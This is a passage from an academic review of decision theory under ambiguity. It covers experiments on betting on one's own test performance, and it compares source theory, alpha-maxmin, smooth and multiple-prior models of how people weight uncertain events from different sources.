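In the first study, 58 students valued a bet on reaching a score they thought they had an even chance of reaching as highly as a bet with a known 69 percent chance of winning. For bets on their rank, the figure was 63 percent. The average matching probabilities imply a b of about −0.25 for score and −0.19 for rank, and an a of about 0.4 for both. The students underestimated their scores. Their beliefs, measured by bisection, averaged 50.1 percent, while the true average was 55.4 percent. The matching probabilities implied an average of 54.7 percent, so an analyst who treated them as beliefs would have concluded that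 the students judged themselves well. That figure was close to the true average because the students liked betting on themselves, which largely offset their underestimation.

In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned online participants 20 easy or 20 hard puzzles and also used an urn with balls of four colours in unknown proportions. They analysed data from the 289 people who understood the instructions. The table gives the average matching probabilities for events that people considered 25, 50 and 75 percent likely, and the insensitivity figures for rank are derived from these averages.

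| Bet | Test | 25% | 50% | 75% | Aversion b | Insensitivity a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Easy | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.21 | 0.63 |
| Rank | Easy | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Score | Hard | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 0.54 |
| Rank | Hard | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.57 |

People were less averse to betting on their own performance than on the urn, significantly so in every case except rank on the hard test (p = 0.083). They were also less sensitive to likelihood for score and rank than for the urn (all p < 0.001). According to the paper, this difference in sensitivity contradicts the 2011 suggestion that attitudes to different sources differ only in pessimism.

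Pride in one's success or the wish for credit cannot easily explain the low b. Although every matching probability concerned doing well, the bisection implies that people also liked betting on having done badly. Suppose a person values a bet on "at least 70 percent" as highly as a known 62 percent chance, and is equally willing to bet on "below 70 percent". She must then value the second bet at 62 percent too, so the two values add up to 1.24, whatever she believes. People may feel that they know more about how the test went than about an urn, as the competence hypothesis predicts.

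The evidence on insensitivity is less secure. People who took the easy test were fairly sure of their score, with a typical standard deviation of 10 percentage points. So the scores that split their beliefs into quarters were only about 7 points apart, little more than one of the 20 questions, but the procedure measured them to the nearest 5 points. Events recorded as 25 or 75 percent likely may really have been closer to or further from one half, and such errors flatten the measured response to likelihood. The urn avoids this problem because symmetry fixes its probabilities. People also had the most practice by the time they reached the urn, which always came last. Insensitivity was slightly higher for scores on the easy test, where beliefs were narrower, than on the hard one (p = 0.080), as would be expected if measurement error contributed.

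The effect of difficulty on aversion is easier to trust, because the tests were assigned at random and the two groups did not differ in their attitude to the urn. People were 0.12 to 0.16 less averse after the easy test, and this held when the researchers controlled for how competent people had felt beforehand. So even for a source as specific as one's own score on a puzzle test, attitudes depend on how hard the test was.

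## What models of ambiguity assume about sources

The indexes a and b describe how a person bets, but they don't explain why she bets differently on her own test score than on an urn. Economists have built several families of models to explain such differences. In some, her taste for uncertainty changes with the source, while in others only the amount of ambiguity she perceives changes. How to read the experiments therefore depends on the model, because the same two pairs of indexes can reflect a change of taste in one model and a constant taste in another.

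### Probabilities within a source but not across sources

In *Event Exchangeability*, Chew and Sagi (2004) asked when we can infer from a person's choices that she assigns probabilities to events. Their test relies on exchangeable events. Two events are exchangeable if she is always indifferent to swapping the prizes attached to them, and comparable if one contains a part that is exchangeable with the other.

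One example is an urn with 50 red balls, numbered 1 to 50, and 50 balls that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Suppose green is exchangeable with red balls 1 to n. By symmetry, blue is exchangeable with the next n red balls, so "green or blue" is exchangeable with red balls 1 to 2n. But "green or blue" covers 50 balls, so it is also exchangeable with all 50 red balls. Both can hold only if n = 25, so the decision maker gives green a probability of 0.25.

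The argument fails for someone who dislikes betting on the unknown colours. She may be as willing to bet on green as on red balls 1 to 20. If the two events were exchangeable, she would value a bet on "green or blue" only as much as a bet on 40 red balls, yet she knows that 50 balls are green or blue. No set of red balls is exchangeable with green, so green and red are not comparable.

Chew and Sagi define a source as a self-contained collection of comparable events that cannot be enlarged without losing this property. They call it a small world, a term from Savage. Under weak conditions, a person has a unique set of probabilities within each small world but not necessarily across small worlds. The published version, *Small worlds* (Chew and Sagi, 2008), interprets ambiguity aversion as greater risk aversion in one small world than in another.

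People may treat two sources of uncertainty differently even when they know as much about one as the other. In one illustration, people choose between betting that the sixteenth digit of √13 is even and betting that the sixteenth digit of √14 is even. A resident of Hong Kong may prefer √13, because "14" sounds like "die for sure" in Cantonese, while a resident of the San Francisco area may prefer √14.

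A difference in risk aversion could come from the utility of money or from the weights of events. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues) points out that prospect theory and the multiple-prior models both require utility to be the same for known and unknown probabilities, because they represent attitudes to ambiguity through the weights. The two-urn experiment of 2011 supports this assumption, since the students' median utility powers for the two urns were nearly equal. *Sources of Uncertainty and Subjective Prices* (Cappelli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2018) is less restrictive, letting attitudes vary with the source and adding subjective prices that convert outcomes from one source into outcomes from another. Such a price could represent the credit that Heath and Tversky thought people get from winning a bet on a subject they know.

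### One weighting function for each source

In source theory, sources differ only in their weighting functions. Researchers had used source functions for years before Baillon and colleagues gave them an axiomatic foundation in *Source Theory*. Their main results are four theorems about sources that contain events of every size.

For a source to have a source function, a person must neither prefer some of its events to others nor be more sensitive to some than to others. This condition can fail for Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls. Suppose the red balls are numbered 1 to 30, and someone is as willing to bet on black as on red balls 1 to 24, a known chance of 24 in 90. If she treated all the urn's events alike, she would also be equally willing to bet against either. But a bet against red balls 1 to 24 has a known chance of 66 in 90, and she may value a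 bet against black as if its chance were only 54 in 90. She then prefers some of the urn's events to others, so no single function describes her attitude to it.

The second and third theorems use the probability matcher φ from the comparison of domestic and foreign sources, defined by w_foreign(p) = w_domestic(φ(p)). A person prefers the domestic source exactly when φ(p) + φ(1 − p) is at most 1 for every p. She is less sensitive to the foreign source exactly when φ is steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between. According to the fourth theorem, two sources are equally preferred and equally insensitive only if both are uniform and have the same source function. Two uniform sources can therefore differ only in preference, sensitivity, or both.

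Once researchers know a person's probabilities and her source function, they can predict how she values any other investment on that source, including those with more than two outcomes. The prediction also assumes rank-dependent utility, under which the weight of an outcome is the weight of getting at least that much minus the weight of getting more. Suppose an investment pays €1,200, €1,000 or €900 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the source function is w(p) = 0.08 + 0.78p, and utility equals money. The weight of the best outcome is w(0.3) = 0.314, the weight of the middle one is w(0.7) − w(0.3) = 0.626 − 0.314 = 0.312, and the weight of the worst is the remaining 0.374. The investment is worth €1,025.40 to her, compared with an average payoff of €1,030.

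The theory does not predict the function for a source that nobody has measured. Baillon and colleagues expect people to be less sensitive to unfamiliar sources, but this is an empirical conjecture, and the evidence from Gutierrez and Kemel is mixed.

### A fixed taste and a varying set of probabilities

In multiple-prior models, a person considers many probabilities possible for the same event. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known version, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. Under this model, she values a bet by its expected utility under the least favourable probabilities in her set. In the less extreme alpha-maxmin model, she also considers the most favourable probabilities, and gives a weight of α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. (This α is unrelated to the one in Prelec's curve.) If α is a taste that stays the same across sources, but the set of probabilities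 depends on the source, her bets can still differ from one source to another.

A convenient set starts from one probability measure P and allows for the possibility that it is wrong. It contains every mixture

(1 − δ)P + δQ,

where Q can be any probability measure at all. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much ambiguity she perceives.

Take an event E that is neither impossible nor certain. Its lowest probability in the set is (1 − δ)P(E), when Q gives E no chance. Its highest is (1 − δ)P(E) + δ, when Q makes E certain. With a utility of 1 for the prize and 0 for nothing, a bet on E is worth

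α(1 − δ)P(E) + (1 − α)[(1 − δ)P(E) + δ] = (1 − α)δ + (1 − δ)P(E).

This is the neo-additive line c + s·p, with c = (1 − α)δ and s = 1 − δ. Because the model assumes expected utility for known probabilities, the value is also her matching probability for E. The two indexes follow:

a = 1 − s = δ

b = 1 − s − 2c = δ − 2(1 − α)δ = δ(2α − 1)

Insensitivity equals perceived ambiguity, which is why researchers read index a as perceived ambiguity. The aversion index b depends on both taste and perception, so it differs between two sources if someone has α = 0.6 for both but perceives little ambiguity in one and a lot in the other.

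| Perceived ambiguity δ | Line | a | b | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.70p | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 + 0.30p | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Her α is 0.6 for both sources, but her b is more than twice as high for the second, so a researcher who treated b as a measure of her taste would conclude that she dislikes the second source much more.

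Conversely, if her b stayed at 0.14 while δ fell from 0.7 to 0.3, her α would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.73. The Dutch surveys found that aversion is stable across sources, but they measured aversion by b (or half of it). If b is stable while a changes, α must change too, except for people whose b is zero. Someone can therefore accept the survey results and still reject the idea of a constant taste.

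If α can differ between sources, the model can reproduce any straight source function with b between −a and a, by setting δ = a and α = (1 + b/a)/2. The two models also agree on investments with several outcomes. For the line 0.08 + 0.78p, δ is 0.22 and α is about 0.64. The alpha-maxmin value of the investment in the previous example is 0.78 times its average payoff, plus 0.08 times the best outcome and 0.14 times the worst, which again comes to €1,025.40. When the source function is straight in this way, bets on a single source cannot distinguish the two models. Across sources the models differ, because source theory lets a and b vary independently, while a fixed α keeps b proportional to a.

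### Choices that could tell the two descriptions apart

If α is fixed, b must be proportional to a, so measuring both indexes on two sources is enough to test that assumption. The table extends the earlier calculation, which used Henkel's averages, to five comparisons. In each one, the α calculated from the first source implies a value of b for the second, which the table compares with the measured value.

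| Study | First source (a, b) | Second source (a) | b with α fixed | Measured b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Urn (0.81, 0.15) | Indian districts (0.55) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Li and colleagues | Urn (0.81, 0.15) | Viruses (0.34) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Henkel | Weather in four days (0.49, −0.13) | Weather in eight weeks (0.67) | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Von Gaudecker and colleagues | AEX (0.58, 0.07) | Winter temperature (0.63) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
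| Lotito and colleagues | Urn (0.30, 0.10) | Real events (0.45) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the Rotterdam experiment with viruses, a fixed α accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.12 fall in aversion, so most of that fall may have been a change in perception. In the last three comparisons, insensitivity rose, so a fixed α would require b to move further from zero, but it did not. In every row, the measured b is closer to zero than predicted. This is evidence against a fixed α, but it is not strong, because several of the gaps are small and averages can mislead if α and δ are correlated across people. Testing proportionality person by person would be better, but it would need more precise measurements of a than most surveys provide.

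The sign of b gives a simpler test. A person with a fixed α is averse to every ambiguous source if α is above one half and likes them all if it is below. Tversky and Fox's students preferred betting on San Francisco's temperature to betting on chance, but preferred chance to Beijing's temperature, and no single α can produce both preferences. Noise can also reverse the sign of b for someone whose b is near zero, so only individuals with clear preferences in both directions are good evidence against a fixed α.

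A third test compares the sizes of b and a, since b can never exceed a when α lies between 0 and 1. The average student in the 2011 experiment with natural sources had an aversion (b) of 0.24 to foreign temperature and an a-insensitivity (a) of about zero. This result counts against the particular set of probabilities as much as against a fixed α. Suppose the set instead contains every measure that differs from P by at most 0.12 for any event. Then for events with probabilities between 0.12 and 0.88, the weight is P(E) − 0.12(2α − 1). This line has a slope of 1, so a is 0, and b is 0.24 when α is 1. A person with such a set perceives ambiguity but is not insensitive. Whether a measures perceived ambiguity therefore depends on the shape of the set, which nobody observes directly.

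Events on which all plausible probabilities agree avoid this problem. Chew, Li and Sagi used such events in their experiments, including the last digits of share prices. The plausible probabilities of an even digit are practically identical, so a multiple-prior model with a fixed attitude to ambiguity predicts no preference between the last digits of two different shares. Source theory and the small worlds of Chew and Sagi allow such a preference. Chew, Li and Sagi found a preference for the familiar, which favours an attitude that depends on the source.

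Chew, Miao and Zhong (2023), in *Ellsberg meets Keynes at an urn*, relate this to a disagreement between John Maynard Keynes and Ellsberg. Keynes, who described the two urns in 1921, explained the preference for the known urn as a preference between sources, while Ellsberg explained it as pessimism about the possible compositions of the unknown urn. In two experiments, Chew, Miao and Zhong found that people's attitudes to last-digit events were substantially linked to their attitudes to ambiguous urns and to the corresponding compound risks. Some of what looks like pessimism about unknown probabilities may therefore be a general attitude that also appears when the probabilities are almost fully known.

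### The smooth model

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, also gives a person several possible probability measures, but she attaches a likelihood to each. She works out the expected utility of a bet under each measure p, transforms it by an increasing function h, and averages the results:

Σ μ(p) h(expected utility under p).

Here μ(p) is the likelihood she gives to p. A concave h makes her ambiguity averse, much as a concave utility function makes people risk averse. Economists usually hold h constant across sources and let μ vary.

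Suppose h is the square root, and she thinks an urn is equally likely to be 25 or 75 percent red. A bet on red is worth (0.5 × √0.25 + 0.5 × √0.75)² = 0.47, in units where the prize has a utility of 1. The same bet on another urn, which she thinks is equally likely to be entirely red or entirely black, is worth only 0.25. Her index b is about 0.07 for the first urn and 0.50 for the second, although h is the same. As with a fixed α, her aversion seems to depend on the source, but only her perception of the ambiguity does.

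The two models make different predictions about a person who neither likes nor dislikes ambiguity. In the alpha-maxmin model with α = 0.5, she has b = 0 but still responds weakly to likelihood, so the value of a measures how much ambiguity she perceives. In the smooth model, she has a linear h, so her bets depend only on the average of the probabilities she considers, and the amount of ambiguity she perceives doesn't affect them.

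For the same reason, the smooth model has trouble explaining why some people seek ambiguity for unlikely events and avoid it for likely ones. With a concave h, a bet on one colour in ten can never be worth more than a known 10 percent chance, but the median Rotterdam student valued it as much as a known 34 or 35 percent chance. An h that is convex for low values and concave for high ones could fit this reversal for one prize. But the students showed it for three quite different pairs of outcomes, and a single h would have to switch from convex to concave between the two outcomes of each pair. Baillon and colleagues conclude that ambiguity attitudes depend mainly on events, not on outcomes, and they cite a 2017 experiment by Chew, Miao and Zhong in which models built on events fit better than the smooth model.

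### Which models predict choices best

In *An experimental test of prospect theory for predicting choice under ambiguity*, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014) compared how well models predicted choices. Prospect theory with source functions predicted better than subjective expected utility, Choquet expected utility, maxmin, alpha-maxmin and maxmax (in which people consider only the most favourable probabilities). The comparison did not include the smooth model.

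The result against Choquet expected utility is informative because that theory gives every event its own weight, so for gains it can fit anything a source function can. For eight colours, it has 254 free weights, while the source method needs seven probabilities and, with a curve like Prelec's, two parameters. A model with too many free weights fits the noise in the first set of choices and predicts the next set badly.

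Georgalos reached a similar ranking in *An Experimental Test of the Predictive Power of Dynamic Ambiguity Models* (2019). Participants allocated money in two stages, and the uncertainty came from a bingo blower, a transparent machine that tosses coloured balls about. A dynamic version of prospect theory predicted best, closely followed by Choquet expected utility, while multiple-prior models predicted well for only a few people. John Hey and Noemi Pace (2014) compared five models and found that the theoretically more sophisticated ones were not always much better. Other comparisons have favoured maxmin and maxmax, so the ranking is not settled.

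These contests provide little evidence about sources. Georgalos used one device throughout, and a model can predict a person's new bets on a bingo blower very well without predicting how she would bet on a foreign share. A contest about sources would fit each model to a person's bets on two sources, then use her answers to a handful of questions about a third to predict her other bets on it. If α were the same for every source, a model that fixed it would have an advantage, since only δ would be left to estimate for the third source.

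### Objections to source functions

A theory with a separate function for every source can be tested within each source, because the source must be uniform and one function must fit all bets on it. The 2011 tests on natural sources found one violation in six cases. Critics can therefore not object that the theory explains anything within a source, though they can still object that it lets the function differ freely between sources. Baillon and colleagues direct a similar objection at other models. They argue that general non-additive weights are too numerous to measure beyond the simplest cases, that sets of probabilities are even harder to measure, and that the likelihoods over probabilities in the smooth model are harder still. Researchers who use these models have to add strong assumptions about functional form, which may then drive the results.

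The objection is stronger across sources because each new source adds two free parameters, and source theory does not restrict how they relate to those for other sources. The fixed-α model does restrict them, although the comparisons above suggest that its restriction is somewhat wrong. Source functions would be less open to this objection if researchers could predict them from something measurable in advance, such as how much a person knows about the source.

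Another objection is that researchers can define the sources after seeing the data. If someone bets differently on warm and cold days, an analyst could call these two separate sources and keep the theory. The experiments in the preceding sections mostly avoid this problem, because the researchers defined the sources beforehand by the mechanism that produced the uncertainty. Baillon and colleagues regard defining sources beforehand as the normal case, but prove that their comparisons of sources also hold when an analyst infers the sources from choices.

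Chew and Sagi show how to make that inference. Starting from two events, an analyst works out which other events would have to belong to the same small world, then checks whether they are all comparable. Chew and Sagi acknowledge that this test cannot identify the known urn in Ellsberg's two-urn problem, because each urn forms its own small world with its own probabilities. An outsider needs further information about which probabilities are known.

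Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, solve a similar problem for choices with known probabilities. In their example, a person is indifferent between a holiday in Rome and $3,000, between New York and $2,950, and between Barcelona and $2,800. She is risk neutral about money, so a coin toss between $3,000 and $2,800 is worth $2,900 to her, which is less than New York is worth. Yet she prefers a coin toss between Rome and Barcelona to New York. She treats mountain holidays like money, so the relevant groups are city holidays and everything else in the example, rather than holidays and money as an outsider might guess.

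Dillenberger and Lu show how to identify such groups from a person's choices. Two prizes belong together if, whenever she is indifferent between two lotteries over them and any third prize, she remains indifferent after both lotteries are mixed with that third prize. Apart from special cases, the resulting groups are unique. The theorem does not apply directly to sources of uncertainty, because it concerns groups of prizes rather than events, but it shows that a theory can let attitudes vary by domain without letting the analyst choose the domains.

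The three-colour urn is the hardest case for source functions. Multiple-prior models handle it with one set of priors, in which red has a probability of 1/3 and black has a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If the worst case gets a weight of α = 0.6, a bet on black is worth 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27, less than the 0.33 for red. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 0.60, less than the 0.67 for "black or yellow", so the model predicts the choices that Ellsberg described.

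Source theory has to split Ellsberg's urn into two sources, and Chew and Sagi show how to do this with a similar urn of four colours. The method first treats black against yellow as an ambiguous source. If each colour has a weight of 0.4 within that source and utility equals money, €100 on black is worth the same as €40 on "black or yellow". That event has a known probability of 2/3, so the bet on black is worth €26.70. The same bet is worth €33.30 on red and €60 on "red or yellow". These values match those of the multiple-prior model, but the method needs an extra assumption that the €40 does not depend on what the bet pays if the ball is red. Multiple-prior models have the advantage whenever one mechanism mixes known and unknown probabilities like this.

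### Separating perception from attitude

The alpha-maxmin and smooth models both distinguish how much ambiguity a person perceives from how she feels about it, but simple bets reveal the two only under assumptions about the set of probabilities. In *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) describes choices that would reveal each separately. The paper concerns changes in how well off a person is, rather than differences between sources. Experiments suggest that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off, and Ozbek asks whether their perception changes, or their attitude, or both.

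In this version of the smooth model, the possible outcomes fall into groups, one for each probability measure a person considers. Suppose an investor is unsure whether there will be a recession. "Recession and the share rises" and "recession and the share falls" form one group, and the same two share movements without a recession form another. Within a group, only average utility counts, so the trade-offs she accepts reveal her probabilities. If she would just accept losing two units of utility if the share rises in a recession in return for gaining one if it falls, she thinks a fall is twice as likely as a rise in a recession. Her trade-offs between groups then reveal how likely she thinks a recession is and how curved her h is.

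An analyst could make the same measurements for two sources instead of two levels of wealth and see which part changes. This would be a much more direct test than comparing b with a. But the method only works if the final outcome reveals which probability measure was correct. An investor will find out whether there was a recession, but drawing one ball from an unknown urn does not reveal the urn's composition. The analyst also cannot use the method to find the groups for a person whose h is linear, because she trades off between groups exactly as she does within them.

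Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, studies the same variation across utility levels, using event weights inferred from choices. Suppose a person is indifferent between a sure utility of 50 and a bet that adds 10 units if event A happens and subtracts 8 if it doesn't. Her weight for A at that level is 8/(10 + 8) = 0.44. If at a level of 80 she is indifferent when the loss is 9 and the gain is still 10, her weight there is 9/19 = 0.47. Ozbek states that such a change may reflect perception, attitude or both, and does not try to separate them.

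Variation of this kind could be mistaken for a difference between sources. If a researcher offers a €1,000 prize for bets on the weather and a €20 prize for bets on an urn, the two sets of weights may differ because the prizes do. The Rotterdam comparison of Indian districts with an urn avoided this problem by keeping the prize the same.
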